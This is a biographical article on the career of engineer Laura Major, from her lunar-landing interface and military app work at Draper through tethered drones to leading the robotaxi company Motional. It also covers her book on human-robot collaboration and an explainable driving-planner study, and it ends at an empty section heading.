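# The career of Laura Major, from Draper Laboratory and Aria Insights to leading Motional

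## Education and twelve years at Draper Laboratory, to 2017

Laura Major is an engineer and the president and chief executive of Motional, a Boston company that develops driverless taxis. Since 2005 she has worked on how people and autonomous machines do a job together, first in spacecraft and military equipment and later in drones and cars. She spent the first twelve of those years at Draper Laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

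According to The Boston Globe (2023), Major has a bachelor's degree in industrial and systems engineering from the Georgia Institute of Technology and a master's in aeronautics and astronautics from MIT. The Org's career profile, *Laura Major*, dates the bachelor's degree to 2002. She told VentureFizz's *Lead(H)er Profile* that she studied at Georgia Tech under Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer and a pioneer of research on how people and robots interact. At MIT she wrote her thesis under R. John Hansman and graduated in 2005.

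The thesis, Major (2005), is about air traffic control over the oceans, where controllers received aircraft positions only at long intervals. Better equipment could supply positions far more often, but airlines would not all pay for it at once, so controllers would have to handle both kinds of aircraft together, with different rules on how far apart they had to stay. Major did field studies at control centers in New York, Oakland and Reykjavik and then ran an experiment. Workload was higher and awareness of the traffic was lower in mixed airspace than when the two kinds were kept apart, and the well-equipped aircraft lost part of their gain in efficiency. She suggested separating the airspace by equipment. The thesis is in the field of human-automation interaction, the study and design of how people and automatic systems share tasks, information and control, and she has stayed in that field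 since.

Draper Laboratory began as the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, which in 1961 became the first member of the Apollo development team. It took the name Draper in 1970 and became an independent not-for-profit corporation in 1973, according to MIT. Major joined in 2005 as a cognitive engineer, someone who designs equipment around how people notice, remember and decide. Career Girls' *Laura Major* describes the work as a mix of psychology and engineering. The work mostly produced decision-support tools, which are software or displays that help a person choose without choosing for them.

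She created a new group at Draper, which according to The Org grew from 5 to 15 people. By 2011 she was group leader for human-system collaboration, and by 2014 she was Draper's business lead for human systems and analytics. According to Motional, her final post there was leader of the Information and Cognition Division. At one point she stepped away from running a large technical team to shape new projects with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. She told VentureFizz that this role taught her strategy, business and communication.

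### Choosing where to land on the Moon

The best record of her technical work at Draper is a group of papers on Autonomous Landing and Hazard Avoidance Technology (ALHAT), a NASA project in which Draper was one of the partners. The project aimed to make it possible to land safely anywhere on the Moon, in any light. Apollo crews had landed on fairly smooth, sunlit ground and found their landing point by looking through marks etched on a window.

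With ALHAT, the choice of landing site begins about a kilometer above the ground, when the lander pitches up so that the crew and the sensors can see the landing area. A lidar, which measures distance with laser light, scans the surface at a resolution of about 10 centimeters, even in complete darkness. Software called the Autonomous Flight Manager turns the scan into a map, marks the slopes and rough patches that are too dangerous to land on, and proposes alternatives to the planned site. It ranks them by safety, fuel use and nearness to what the crew came to visit.

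Then the crew compare the map with the view. A scenario in Energy Daily puts them above Shackleton, a crater near the south pole. The rim and the boulders are where the briefings placed them, but ALHAT also shows a steep crater 20 feet wide, just left of the center of the landing zone. If the crew dislike the proposed sites, they can change the weight on each goal and get new ones. Otherwise they compare the sites in detail, pick one and press a button, and the lander flies there. Zarrin Chua, a Georgia Tech graduate researcher who worked with Major on the problem, compares choosing a site to parking with an almost empty tank, when the driver wants a space near the door and away from other cars. The comparison is from Chua (2009), *Analysis of Human-System Interaction For Landing Point Redesignation*, which Major did not co-write.

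Seconds matter during a lunar landing because the lander can run out of fuel. According to *Developing a Prototype ALHAT Human System Interface for Landing* (Hirsh, Chua and colleagues, 2011), Apollo 11 used an extra 180 kilograms of fuel on manual hovering and the search for a site. Hovering burned about 5 kilograms a second, so the extra fuel amounts to about 36 seconds.

Major was one of the six co-authors of that paper, which Robert Hirsh of NASA led. It contains this work's clearest account of task allocation, the division of a job's steps between the person and the machine. The team split the landing decision into four steps and asked who does each.

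| Step | Apollo | ALHAT | Robotic lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the ground and displays | Crew and computer | Crew and computer | Computer |
| Propose sites | Crew | Crew and computer | Computer |
| Choose a site | Crew | Crew, or the computer if time runs out | Computer |
| Fly to the site | Crew and computer | Computer | Computer |

On a published ten-level scale of automation, Apollo sits at level 2 and a robotic lander at level 10, while ALHAT has elements of levels 6 and 7. The team warned that the levels are not amounts, so it would be wrong to call ALHAT three times as automated as Apollo. The computer's most consequential role is in choosing a landing site. Its display supports the crew's decision, but if they have not chosen when the time is up, the lander diverts to the top-ranked site by itself.

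### How long the choice takes

In *Task Modeling for Lunar Landing Redesignation*, Chua and Major (2009) estimated how much time the crew needed. They did this without testing anyone, using a method from research on office computers that breaks a task into tiny standard actions and adds up their times: 1.2 seconds for a thought, 0.62 for a choice, 1.15 to move a hand to a control, and 0.2 to press a button. By this method, comparing two alternative sites with the planned one takes fourteen thoughts, two choices and two reach-and-press movements, or 20.74 seconds.

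They ran 480 combinations of conditions through the model. The estimated times ranged from about 25 seconds, with one site, simple ground and no change of goals, to about 5 minutes, with five sites, rough ground and four changes of goals. Comparing sites took up most of the 5 minutes. Their reference display could show details of only two sites at a time, and five sites make ten pairs, so a crew who checked every pair would spend about 207 seconds on comparison alone. Changing goals late also added time, because the software had to propose new sites and the crew had to start again. Crews changed the goals with three sliders that had no numerical readout.

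Major may have been criticizing her own design. The reference display came from a 2008 paper by Forest, Cohanim and Brady, and this Forest is probably Major. MIT's catalogue lists Forest and Hansman (2005), *Experimental Analysis of the Integration of Mixed Surveillance Frequency into Oceanic Air*, a paper on the subject of her thesis, under "Forest, Laura Major".

A second paper from 2009, *Modeling Cockpit Interface Usage During Lunar Landing Redesignation* by Chua, Major and Feigh, started from the objection that no astronaut would check ten pairs. It drew on the psychologist Gary Klein's theory that experts under pressure look for a familiar pattern, imagine how one option would play out, and stop at the first option that is good enough. Apollo 12's crew had trained to spot a group of craters that looked like a snowman. A representative of NASA's astronaut office agreed that future crews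 would probably do the same, and would then judge quickly whether the proposed sites suited the ground they expected. To do that, they need a mental model of the software, a working idea of what it is doing and what it will do next, including where it ought to put its sites. The crew stop for a closer look only when the ground does not match their expectations.

The three also redesigned the display to show four sites at once, with slope, roughness and reachable area drawn on the map. Five "hot keys" replaced the sliders. One prioritized safety, with a weight of perhaps 90, and gave fuel and nearness 5 each. The others favored fuel, favored nearness, balanced all three goals or restored the weights from mission planning. They estimated that a hot key took 0.82 seconds to use, against 2.35 for a dial they also considered. The crew lost fine control over the weights, which the three thought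 was an acceptable tradeoff during a landing.

The model behind their estimate is a sum. In the form that Chua printed in the follow-up report, the time in seconds is

T = 4.8α + 2.4ε + 2.02n + 1.2(n + 1)(H + Π + 2) + 5.72

Here α is the number of sites the crew examine closely, including the planned one, and n is the number of times they change goals. H is the number of terrain patterns, and Π is the number of places they want to land near. ε is 0 if the ground matches their training and 1 if it does not. The 2009 paper treats three sites, one change of goals and ground that matches training as the normal case. In that case, with one pattern and one place of interest, the sum is 31.7 seconds. Chua and colleagues gave a range of 31 to 36 seconds for one place of interest, and estimated that this reduced the time by about half compared with the older display.

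That half needs some caution because they changed the display and the crew's assumed behavior together, so it is hard to tell how much the display alone would save. Again there were no participants. They assumed that astronauts make no mistakes and that the software can always find three new alternatives, which extreme terrain might not offer. They also called for further validation.

Some of it came from Chua's own report, which includes an experiment in a mock cockpit. People did some steps at the same time and skipped others instead of following them in order. They chose better than similar automation when safety and nearness mattered most, and worse when fuel did. This comparison is more useful for task allocation than the timings, because it supports giving the crew the choice on some missions and is a reason for doubt on others. Hirsh and colleagues later cited the same report for an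 estimate of 12 to 28 seconds, so the model's estimate of 31 to 36 seconds seems to have been too high.

### What the astronauts changed

By 2011 the work had moved from calculation to screens that astronauts could try. Hirsh and colleagues describe three screens, one for the state of the vehicle, one for its path and one for choosing the landing site. The landing-site screen had started in 2008 with hazards drawn by hand on a coarse map. The later version marked the three best sites with colored circles and drew a larger circle around the area the lander could reach on its remaining fuel. The path screen came from an astronaut's suggestion in a 2009 evaluation. The team tried to limit clutter, but the astronauts asked for more information and nearly every revision added indicators. This is a weakness of user feedback, because people seldom ask a designer to remove anything, and a crowded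 screen takes longer to read while the lander is burning fuel.

The evaluations began on ordinary office monitors and moved to a cockpit mockup inside a dome at NASA's Johnson Space Center, with the lunar surface projected around it. The paper gives neither the number of astronauts nor any measured times, and lists quantitative measurement as future work. It is therefore good evidence of what astronauts wanted to see, but poor evidence of whether seeing it would help them land better. In a field test in July 2010, the team brought a commercial display meant to improve the operator's awareness of the flight, but the operator on board was too busy with the main tests to explore it properly, so the question remained open.

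Major was lead author of a companion paper, *Crew Office evaluation of a precision lunar landing system* (Major, Duda and Hirsh, 2011). The paper reports on sessions with astronauts and mission operations staff, and draws lessons from the Space Shuttle for a cockpit in which the crew supervise an automatic landing. Major, Duda and Hirsh call the result a first-order analysis of the crew's tasks.

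### Equipment for soldiers

Less of her military work is public. Her biography in the 2011 display paper lists autonomy for small unmanned aircraft, handheld devices, an Air Force equipment study for which she was technical director, and several classified programs she managed. According to Career Girls, she also put on full gear and joined special operations soldiers on simulated missions to see what decisions they had to make.

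The exception is ATAK, the Android Terminal Assault Kit, a map app for phones and tablets that troops use to call in air support. Draper began work on it in 2010, according to Defense Daily because of an accident in which soldiers called a strike on their own position. The operator had entered the enemy's location in a GPS receiver and then changed the batteries, and the receiver reset the location when it restarted. The operator didn't know the location had changed and couldn't tell from a row of digits. The same mistake is much easier to see on a map that shows friendly and enemy positions in different colors.

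The laptops that troops already had for calling in air support were better suited to an operations center than to combat. "It's another thing to deal with those issues while someone is shooting at you," Major said in Draper's *Android App Makes it Easier for Troops to Call in Air Support* (2013). In live-fire exercises with F-16 and A-10 aircraft, the app required at least 50% fewer clicks than the laptops. Draper's engineers had gone through military training exercises, and they designed the app so that a 15-minute video could replace days or weeks of training. Special operations forces began limited use of a prototype overseas in 2013.

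These figures come from the developer, and the release does not give the number of users. The safety claim is weaker still because it rests on opinion rather than a count of accidents. Experienced operators in the exercises expected the app to make friendly fire and civilian casualties much less likely. Draper also led a group of companies on the project. Major headed its human-centered engineering, and public accounts do not separate her part of the design from her colleagues'.

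In October 2014, Major received the Society of Women Engineers' Emerging Leader award, her best-known honor from these years, and the announcement featured ATAK prominently. The award goes to women with 10 to 15 years of engineering experience whose technical excellence has led to significant accomplishments (Draper, 2014). *Sandia women honored* (2017), a Sandia Lab News article on a later winner, describes it similarly. Darryl Sargent, a Draper vice president, credited Major with establishing the laboratory in cognitive and human factors engineering and called the work "in some instances, life saving", but did not name a case. Draper also noted that she had supervised MIT students working toward advanced degrees and helped start a forum for women on the laboratory's staff.

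## From drones to the first Motional robotaxis, 2017 to 2023

In 2017 Major moved to CyPhy Works, a drone maker in Danvers, Massachusetts, founded in 2008 by Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot. Major had led 100 engineers by the end of her time at Draper, while CyPhy had only 35 employees in early 2019. She joined as vice president of engineering and then became chief technology officer, Greiner's last post there. Xconomy's *After Departing CyPhy, Helen Greiner to Help U.S. Army in Robotics* dates Greiner's departure to late 2017, though other reports put it in 2016 or 2018. Comparably's *CyPhy Works Executive Team* lists Major as starting in August 2018, which may be when she was promoted.

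### Drones on a cable

CyPhy's drones flew on a tether. The idea came from the police chief who handled the Columbine school shooting. He said he would have sent officers in sooner if he could have seen inside the building. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Persistence on a Leash*, CyPhy used federal research money to build a pocket-sized drone for buildings, caves and tunnels, and delivered a few to the Air Force. Customers then asked for a larger one that could stay in the air. CyPhy was too small to pursue both, so it sold the larger one as PARC, short for Persistent Aerial Reconnaissance and Communications.

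PARC has six rotors, weighs 15 pounds and can lift a camera or radio of up to six pounds. A cable about as thin as a headphone cord connects it to a ground station, which supplies continuous power. A battery-powered drone can fly for about 30 minutes. PARC's longest flight lasted 200 hours, or more than eight days, Major said in Digital Trends' *CyPhy Works Laura Major talks advances in tethered drones*. The cable also carries commands to the drone and video back to the ground. She called this "immune to any type of interception", which can be true only of the link between the drone and the ground, because CyPhy also had a cloud service that sent the video to people elsewhere.

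A drone on a cable can't go far, but its height partly makes up for this. PARC can see up to 25 miles from 400 feet, the limit under federal aviation rules, according to Demaitre (2018) in *Persistent Drones From CyPhy Works Provide Awareness for Emergencies, New Markets*. That is roughly the distance to the horizon from that height, so no camera could see farther over flat ground. A camera could pick out a person only at a much shorter distance.

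Two PARCs gave Massachusetts emergency managers live video of the Boston Marathon. After hurricanes in Puerto Rico, a PARC carried a 4G relay to help restore communications. At a tank fire in Texas, the view from a drone showed that the firefighting foam was landing 50 yards from the flames.

Major has also described using tethered drones for indoor inspection. Aria Insights, formerly CyPhy, gave oil tankers and pipelines as examples. The drone would enter the confined space and look for places that needed repair, so that people didn't have to go into a dangerous area. The company did not name any customer that had used its drones this way.

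PARC needed almost no piloting. The operator set an altitude and pressed a button, and the drone climbed and held its position. The operator still had to watch the video, and Major worked on reducing that task. In *Autonomous Agents in the Wild*, a short account of her research, she wrote that large amounts of data are useful only if a person can quickly find what matters in them.

Major won a Blue Sky Award at a 2017 robotics symposium in Chile for a paper on consumers' use of automation. She argued that experts had supervised automation in jets and nuclear plants for decades, but untrained consumers were now using it to drive cars and fly drones, with little idea of its limits. Companies design consumer products to delight people, which often conflicts with giving them the information they need when the automation fails. She thought such failures were inevitable, so users had to know enough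 to predict them and compensate for them.

### Nine weeks as Aria Insights

On January 15, 2019, CyPhy renamed itself Aria Insights and shifted its main business from hardware to software. An aria is a group of canaries, which miners once used to detect dangerous gas. Lance Vanden Brook, its chief executive, explained the shift in Xconomy's *Pivot to Software*. He said military and intelligence customers were happy to assign as many people as it took to watch drone video, but commercial customers wanted to cut staff and saw no sense in paying someone to watch for 16 hours.

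Aria's software was meant to monitor the video, pick out things of interest, alert a person when something new appeared, and place the findings on a digital 3D map. Major gave the example of the marathon, where she said the organizers would rather have a system "alerting them when attention is needed" than a raw video feed. With such a system, a person no longer searches the video and only judges what the software has found. This introduces the risk that the person never sees what the software misses.

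Aria planned to launch the software by the end of March and to hire seven to ten more people within a year, but it shut down on March 21, a little over nine weeks after the announcement. Vanden Brook confirmed the date to DRONELIFE in a one-sentence statement that gave no reason. The most likely reason is money. The company had borrowed more than $4.5 million in June 2018, and estimates of its total funding range from $39 million, in DroneDJ's *Drone startup Aria Insights ceases operations* (2019), to more than $46 million, in Global Venturing's *Aria Insights comes down to earth*. Greiner blamed earlier decisions, telling Bloomberg that investors had pushed her to begin commercial sales before she was ready, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on IPVM's *CyPhy 'Unlimited' Flight Time Security Drone Examined*.

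In October 2019 the sensor maker FLIR bought the patents and some of the remaining drones. The Robot Report found that FLIR took on no customers, contracts or former employees, and did not plan to keep selling PARC. Nine weeks was too short to show whether customers would have paid for software that analyzed the video for them.

### From Aptiv to Motional

Later in 2019, Major became chief technology officer for autonomous mobility at Aptiv, a large supplier of car electronics and software. Aptiv's self-driving cars had been carrying Lyft passengers in Las Vegas since 2018, and by September 2019 Aptiv counted more than 70,000 paid rides.

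That month Aptiv and Hyundai Motor Group announced an equally owned joint venture that they valued at $4 billion. Hyundai contributed $1.6 billion in cash and $0.4 billion in engineering services and other resources, while Aptiv contributed its self-driving technology and about 700 employees. Reuters' *Hyundai Motor Group, Aptiv to set up $4 billion self-driving JV* (2019) described Hyundai as a latecomer making its biggest bet yet in the field.

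The two companies completed the deal on March 26, 2020, and named the venture Motional that August. Karl Iagnemma, who had run Aptiv's self-driving unit, became chief executive, and Major became chief technology officer. Hyundai Motor Group's *Laura Major, President and CEO of Motional* (2026) says she helped form the venture but does not describe what she did. At Motional, she led hundreds of engineers, according to her Robotics Summit biography, and was responsible for delivering the company's first two generations of self-driving systems.

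### What Level 4 means

Motional builds cars for Level 4 automation, which means they drive themselves within set places and conditions without needing a person to take over. Level 5, the top of the scale, has no such limits. Motional (2020) left out the limits on Level 4 when it described Level 4 vehicles as ones that "perform all driving tasks". A robotaxi, a self-driving car that carries paying passengers, could be Level 4 even if it could drive itself only in part of Las Vegas.

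A car's level of automation depends on what its makers designed it to do, regardless of who is in it. During testing, a Level 4 car usually has a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel, watches how it drives and can take over. The car is driverless only when it has no safety driver.

In a conventional self-driving system, the driving is a chain of steps that the computer repeats many times a second:

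1. Perception turns the sensor readings into a list of objects, with a position, size and speed for each.
2. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds.
3. The motion planner chooses the path and speed the car will follow.
4. Control turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration, and corrects the car when it drifts.

If a delivery van is blocking the lane and a cyclist is coming up on the left, perception has to detect both. If the software predicts that the cyclist will pass within two seconds, the planner can slow the car, let the cyclist go by and then steer around the van. But if perception misses the cyclist, the planner can't account for them and may choose a smooth path straight into their way, which the control software will follow exactly.

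### The IONIQ 5 robotaxi

In August 2021, Motional and Hyundai unveiled the car that Motional wanted to run without a driver, a version of Hyundai's electric IONIQ 5. It has more than 30 sensors. A long-range lidar scans all around the car and up to 300 meters down the road, which is about 11 seconds of driving at 60 miles an hour. Short-range lidar covers the area close to the car. The car also has long-range and short-range radars, and cameras with different lenses and fields of view. If dust covers a sensor, the car cleans it with air and water.

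Nuno-Whelan (2021), who was in charge of hardware at Motional, explained in *How Motional Built Our Next-Generation Robotaxi in Less Than a Year* that the companies had planned for the factory to install this equipment rather than add it afterwards. Nuno-Whelan wrote that the team chose its parts early and kept them, because late changes are slow and expensive. Settling the parts early also freed engineers to work on the software.

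With no driver to take over, the car needs a second way to do anything essential. Motional (2021) listed backups for steering, braking, power and navigation, but did not explain how they take over when something fails. A remote operator can also connect to the car and direct it to a new path if it encounters something unusual, such as road construction or flooding. Major had worked at Draper on a lander whose crew chose among sites proposed by its computer, whereas the computer in Motional's car makes nearly all the choices itself.

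In November 2023, Motional (2023) announced that the robotaxi was one of the first Level 4 vehicles certified under the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, according to the NHTSA, the federal agency that sets the standards. The US government, unlike those of many other countries, does not approve vehicles before they go on sale, so the certification did not mean that it had approved a self-driving car. The standards apply only to particular parts and functions of a vehicle. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) points out that they are mainly about human-driven cars. Vincent (2021) noted that no federal regulation covered an autonomous vehicle's "driver", meaning its software.

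The certification means that the manufacturer vouches for things like the brakes, lights and crash protection, but it does not establish that the software will detect a pedestrian or choose a safe path. To review safety more broadly, Motional brought in an outside assessor, TÜV SÜD, for an evaluation lasting several years. That evaluation came closer to addressing the software's safety because it included the design of Motional's safety systems, its engineering processes and its cybersecurity.

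### The pilots and the missed dates

Motional ran three services for the public in these years. The oldest, the Lyft service in Las Vegas inherited from Aptiv, had given more than 100,000 rides by August 2020, all with safety drivers. In May 2022 Motional's cars began delivering Uber Eats orders in greater Los Angeles. Motional called these deliveries autonomous but did not say whether anyone was behind the wheel. Someone probably was, because its passenger cars still had safety drivers seven months later.

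Motional's IONIQ 5 robotaxis began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas on December 7, 2022, under a ten-year agreement between the companies. Customers ordered an ordinary Uber, and if the app matched them with a robotaxi, they could accept or decline it. Motional (2022) described the service as groundwork for a driverless one, which it hoped to open to the public in 2023.

It had set earlier dates too, and none of them held.

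| Announced | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Driverless system ready for robotaxi companies in 2022 | Motional's own Uber rides started that December with safety drivers |
| August 2021 | Driverless rides on Lyft, with passenger service due in 2023 | No driverless service in 2023 |
| December 2022 | Driverless rides on Uber in 2023 | Driverless public rides began on December 2, 2026 |

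The last of these plans slipped by almost three years, even counting from the end of 2023. In November 2023 Motional still promised to put production robotaxis into its US services from 2024, but by early 2024 Aptiv was stepping back from the venture, and a funding crisis followed. When Major became chief executive in June 2025, the target was 2026, according to Crowe (2025), in *Motional names Laura Major president, CEO of autonomous vehicle business*. The company met that target with four weeks to spare.

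Major had identified likely reasons for the delays before most of them happened. In October 2020, in Tech Brew's *A Q&A with Motional CTO Laura Major*, she said that many companies had a proof of concept, but that "when you get to a proof of concept, you're not done." She said removing the safety driver would take a safety architecture, proof that it worked, a lot of money and a close partnership with a carmaker, whose schedules are long. Motional was still aiming for 2022 at the time.

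### Public trust

The interview was mainly about whether people would trust these cars. Motional had just commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, and Major was pleased with the results. People who knew more about self-driving were very enthusiastic, and many who had experienced the technology expected it to become a reality soon. But almost two in five respondents thought automated parking was the same thing as a self-driving car.

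She had described this problem of people using automation without understanding its limits in 2017. It is more dangerous in a private car than in a robotaxi, where the passenger has nothing to supervise. A driver who mistakes a parking aid for a self-driving system might stop watching the road.

The survey's positive findings are harder to interpret. Major believed that "seeing is believing" and that rides would win people over. But people who already like the idea of self-driving cars are also more likely to read about them and try them, so the survey can't show that knowledge or experience made anyone enthusiastic. Major also reported that 98% of riders in Las Vegas gave the service five stars out of five. Those riders probably enjoyed the ride, but they had chosen a self-driving car and had a safety driver in front of them, so their ratings are weak evidence of how the public would feel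 about a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

She acknowledged that opening the service to anyone so early was a risk for the company. She said Motional would focus on moving people but was open to other uses. The Uber Eats deliveries began 19 months later. In 2020 she and the MIT roboticist Julie Shah published a book on working with robots.

In 2023 The Boston Globe ranked Major 42nd on its Tech Power Players 50, a list of leaders in the Boston area's technology industry, "for advancements in autonomous vehicle technology". It included the 2022 agreement with Uber among her career milestones. The cars in that service still had safety drivers.

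## The book and research with Julie Shah, 2020 to 2026

Julie Shah, who wrote a book and a *Nature* paper with Major, is a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT and runs its Interactive Robotics Group. She first worked on aircraft autopilots, then took a master's degree in human factors engineering and a doctorate in artificial intelligence. Her laboratory develops robots that work beside people in car and aircraft factories, and tools that help nurses, doctors and fighter pilots make decisions.

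Shah and Major worked across the street from each other, and Major's staff at Draper already shared projects with Shah's students, but they first met at a conference where Major gave a 15-minute talk on early commercial robots. Each was thinking about a book and felt she had no time to write it. In MINDWORKS's *Human-Robot Collaboration with Julie Shah and Laura Majors*, a podcast interview, Major said they decided to write one together to motivate each other "like a gym buddy". MIT AeroAstro's *What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots* dates the meeting to about 2019. Major recalled that she was still at Draper, which she left in 2017, and her memory is probably more accurate. The talk may have been the one in Chile that won her the Blue Sky Award that year, since the subject is much the same.

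### Robots that need help from people

Basic Books published *What To Expect When You're Expecting Robots* in October 2020. In it, Major and Shah (2020) argue that most robots so far have been tools, which do a few tasks under constant human control, and that the next ones will be social. A factory can fence off a robot and arrange the work around it, but a city can't do that with a sidewalk. A delivery robot can keep a standard distance from every lamppost, but that distance may not be enough for someone pushing a stroller and balancing a cup of coffee. A human passerby would see that and step aside.

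Shah develops software meant to pick up such cues. But she told MIT AeroAstro that the book puts equal emphasis on changing how people live, "from our crosswalks to our social norms", so that robots can cope. She and Major base their reasoning on what they call societal entropy, roughly how often a place produces situations that nobody planned for. Thomas Arnold, a researcher at Tufts University's Human-Robot Interaction Lab, gives an example in AI and Faith's *Review of "What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots"*. On a clear road, a driver may only need to know the speed limit. If a branch has fallen, the driver has to think about what other drivers will do, whether the branch could damage the axle and whether a child might walk out to pick it up. Engineers can't write a rule for every such case, so Major and Shah want people to organize streets so that these cases happen less often.

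Robots will still meet situations they can't handle. Major's example for self-driving cars is an intersection where the traffic light is out and a police officer is directing traffic. She thinks a robot can be safe before it can handle everything, as long as it stops when it is stuck and gets help from a remote operator. While it is stopped, though, it is in somebody's way.

### What aviation teaches about trust

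One chapter is titled "When Robots Are Too Good". In Publishers Weekly's *Things to Come* (2020), Major explained that a robot may do its job so well that people rely on it too much, or use it in ways its designers never intended. Shah gave the example of satellite navigation in cars. The better it worked overall, the easier it was for drivers to follow it when it was wrong, and some ended up in lakes and rivers.

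The book approaches this problem through the history of autopilots and the Apollo guidance computers. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots* (2020), Major and Shah also warn that people are more likely to rely inappropriately on a machine that resembles a person. Shah told MINDWORKS about an experiment at Georgia Tech in which a robot guided people out of a building during a simulated fire, with smoke and an alarm. Half of them had just watched the robot malfunction and go in circles, but they still followed it, even into a dark closet with no exit. The participants may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't let them come to harm, so the result could overstate what people would do in a real fire, but it is still hard to explain without a good deal of misplaced trust.

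Major said that in aviation, accidents rose for a while after each new generation of cockpit technology, such as electronic displays and flight management systems, before falling steeply. She thought some of this was unavoidable with complex new technology, because testing and certification can't reveal every way that people will interact with it. This is candid for someone building robotaxis. An early rise in accidents is harder to accept on the street than in the air, because pedestrians, unlike people on an aircraft, have not chosen to take part.

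Major and Shah also resist blaming the user. Shah said that when an industrial robot kills a worker, the investigation usually finds that the worker had forced open a safety door. But the worker had to go in repeatedly to restock the robot, the robot took a long time to restart after a proper shutdown, and the employer was monitoring productivity. She doesn't think another warning in the manual would fix that.

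Major applied similar thinking to software that keeps learning while people use it. She wanted this learning designed very carefully, because if a robot changes its behavior from week to week, the people around it have to relearn what to expect, and engineers have to test each major change before releasing it.

### How a bystander reads a robot

Major and Shah use the word "bystanders" for people who encounter a robot without having chosen to use it. A robotaxi passenger has an app and perhaps some instructions, but a bystander doesn't know where the car is going or what its blind spots are, and from some angles can't tell whether anyone is in the driver's seat.

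Many developers have tried flashing lights and external displays, which bystanders would first have to learn. Major preferred signals that people already understand. Motional found in its studies that pedestrians often judge whether a car will stop by how it slows down, so her engineers considered braking a little earlier and more abruptly than necessary. Pedestrians also listen for the brakes, and the team worked on making them louder. But passengers feel the harder braking too, and a driver following the car has less time to react.

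Military pilots had told Major that they kept far away from early drones such as the Predator because the drones behaved so differently from aircraft with a pilot on board. Keeping away from an unpredictable machine is possible in a large sky, but much less so at a crosswalk. The notes to Greater Than Code's *Robots As "Social Entities" with Laura Major*, a podcast from January 2021, list three qualities under the idea of robots as social entities: observable, predictable and directable. The third is the most difficult to offer bystanders because they have no controls.

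### What companies and cities should share

Major and Shah model the book's proposals on TCAS, the traffic collision avoidance system on most airliners. It detects the transponders of nearby aircraft and, without waiting for ground control, recommends a maneuver to the pilot if two aircraft are on a collision course. Major and Shah propose a similar universal sensor for robots, which would let machines from different manufacturers detect each other and communicate. Two robots could then settle which goes first at an intersection, or avoid a crowded sidewalk.

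TCAS can only detect aircraft that carry a transponder, but sidewalk robots mostly have to avoid people. Shah suggested that people could carry transponders too. A crossing guard, for example, could hold a baton that makes every nearby robot pause while children cross. The baton would not protect a child who runs into the street somewhere else.

Pilots and others in aviation also report their own near misses, so that the whole industry can learn from them before a similar event causes an accident. Major wanted robots to improve in the same way. The Greater Than Code notes also list "safety transcending competition" as a topic. Sharing near misses can help a company's rivals and embarrass the company publicly, so a voluntary system would probably miss some of the most instructive cases.

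Major and Shah suggest that cities create robot lanes, similar to bike lanes. In 2017, a surge of delivery robots in San Francisco congested the sidewalks and endangered older people with disabilities, and the city strictly limited the number of robots. Lanes might have allowed more robots with less danger, though a city would have to take the space from other users.

In the review, Arnold praises the book for considering the setting a robot works in before its abilities, but objects that Major and Shah introduce affordances, the uses that a robot's design invites, without noting how much work others had already done on the idea. Arnold also wants more about disability, and mentions a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that blocked a crosswalk and left a person in a wheelchair stranded in the road. The book's San Francisco example partly addresses this objection, but the Pittsburgh case is more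 serious because the robot had stopped, which designers usually consider safe.

The remaining objection is that the book says too little about collecting data to train robots, including what social norms this might violate and who does the work. It is a fairly strong objection to the book's own proposals, since a transponder that makes a person visible to robots could also record where that person goes. Neither Major nor Shah seems to have replied publicly.

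Major predicted at the time that delivery robots and robotaxis would start to appear in certain cities within about three years and spread more widely over about ten. Motional's own driverless service took six years to arrive.

### A planner that gives its reasons

In the MINDWORKS interview, Major asked whether engineers would have to change how a robot makes decisions before people could understand and predict it. A later paper with Shah tests one way of doing this. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) changed the last step of a motion planner so that it had to work with concepts that people can read. Eoin Kenny, then a researcher at MIT, led the work, and Shah and Momchil Tomov of Motional were its senior authors. The preprint credits Major, one of the nine authors, with project organization and writing.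 *Nature* published the paper on September 2, 2026.

The original planner condenses a description of the scene, including the other road users, the map and the route, into a set of numbers, h. It also generates candidate paths. An encoder, E, combines the scene with each path, and a final layer scores each combination by how closely the path resembles human driving. The car takes the path with the highest score. The team trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving. It drove well, but nobody could tell why it preferred one path to another, because the final layer worked on unlabelled numbers.

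The new method, CW-Net (short for concept-wrapper network), removes that final layer and puts two others in its place. A classifier, C, converts the numbers for each path into values for named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". A new scoring layer, R′, then scores the path from those values alone:

r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

Here τᵢ is candidate path i and r′ᵢ is its score. As before, the planner chooses the path with the highest score. The team left the rest of the planner unchanged. They trained the classifier on scenes labeled by type, and trained the scoring layer to choose the same paths as the original planner.

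Kenny and colleagues call the resulting explanations causally faithful because the planner scores paths only through the concepts. Two paths with identical concept values get identical scores, so any reason for preferring one path must appear in those values. A language model's after-the-fact explanation of a stop has no such connection to the decision, so it can be plausible but wrong.

A causally faithful explanation can also be wrong about the road, because the classifier makes mistakes. In the first preprint, its average recall was 77% and its average precision was 23%, so it found about three quarters of the scenes where a concept applied, but more than three quarters of the labels it gave were wrong. For "close to cyclist" the precision was 0.00, so the classifier either never gave the label or was practically never right when it did. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving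 cars will make mistakes* reports that the team trained the classifier on 130 million examples and describes it as accurate. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports classification errors in the supplementary results of the *Nature* version too.

Although the modified planner chose its path from these unreliable labels, it drove almost exactly as well as the original, differing by less than 1% on every measure in a simulated benchmark. This is probably because the scoring layer receives exact values rather than words, and can learn to use them in whatever way reproduces the original choices. A value of 12% for "close to cyclist" might carry information that has little to do with cyclists. If so, the explanation shows the real numbers behind a decision under labels that can be misleading.

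### Parked cars, a cone and a cyclist

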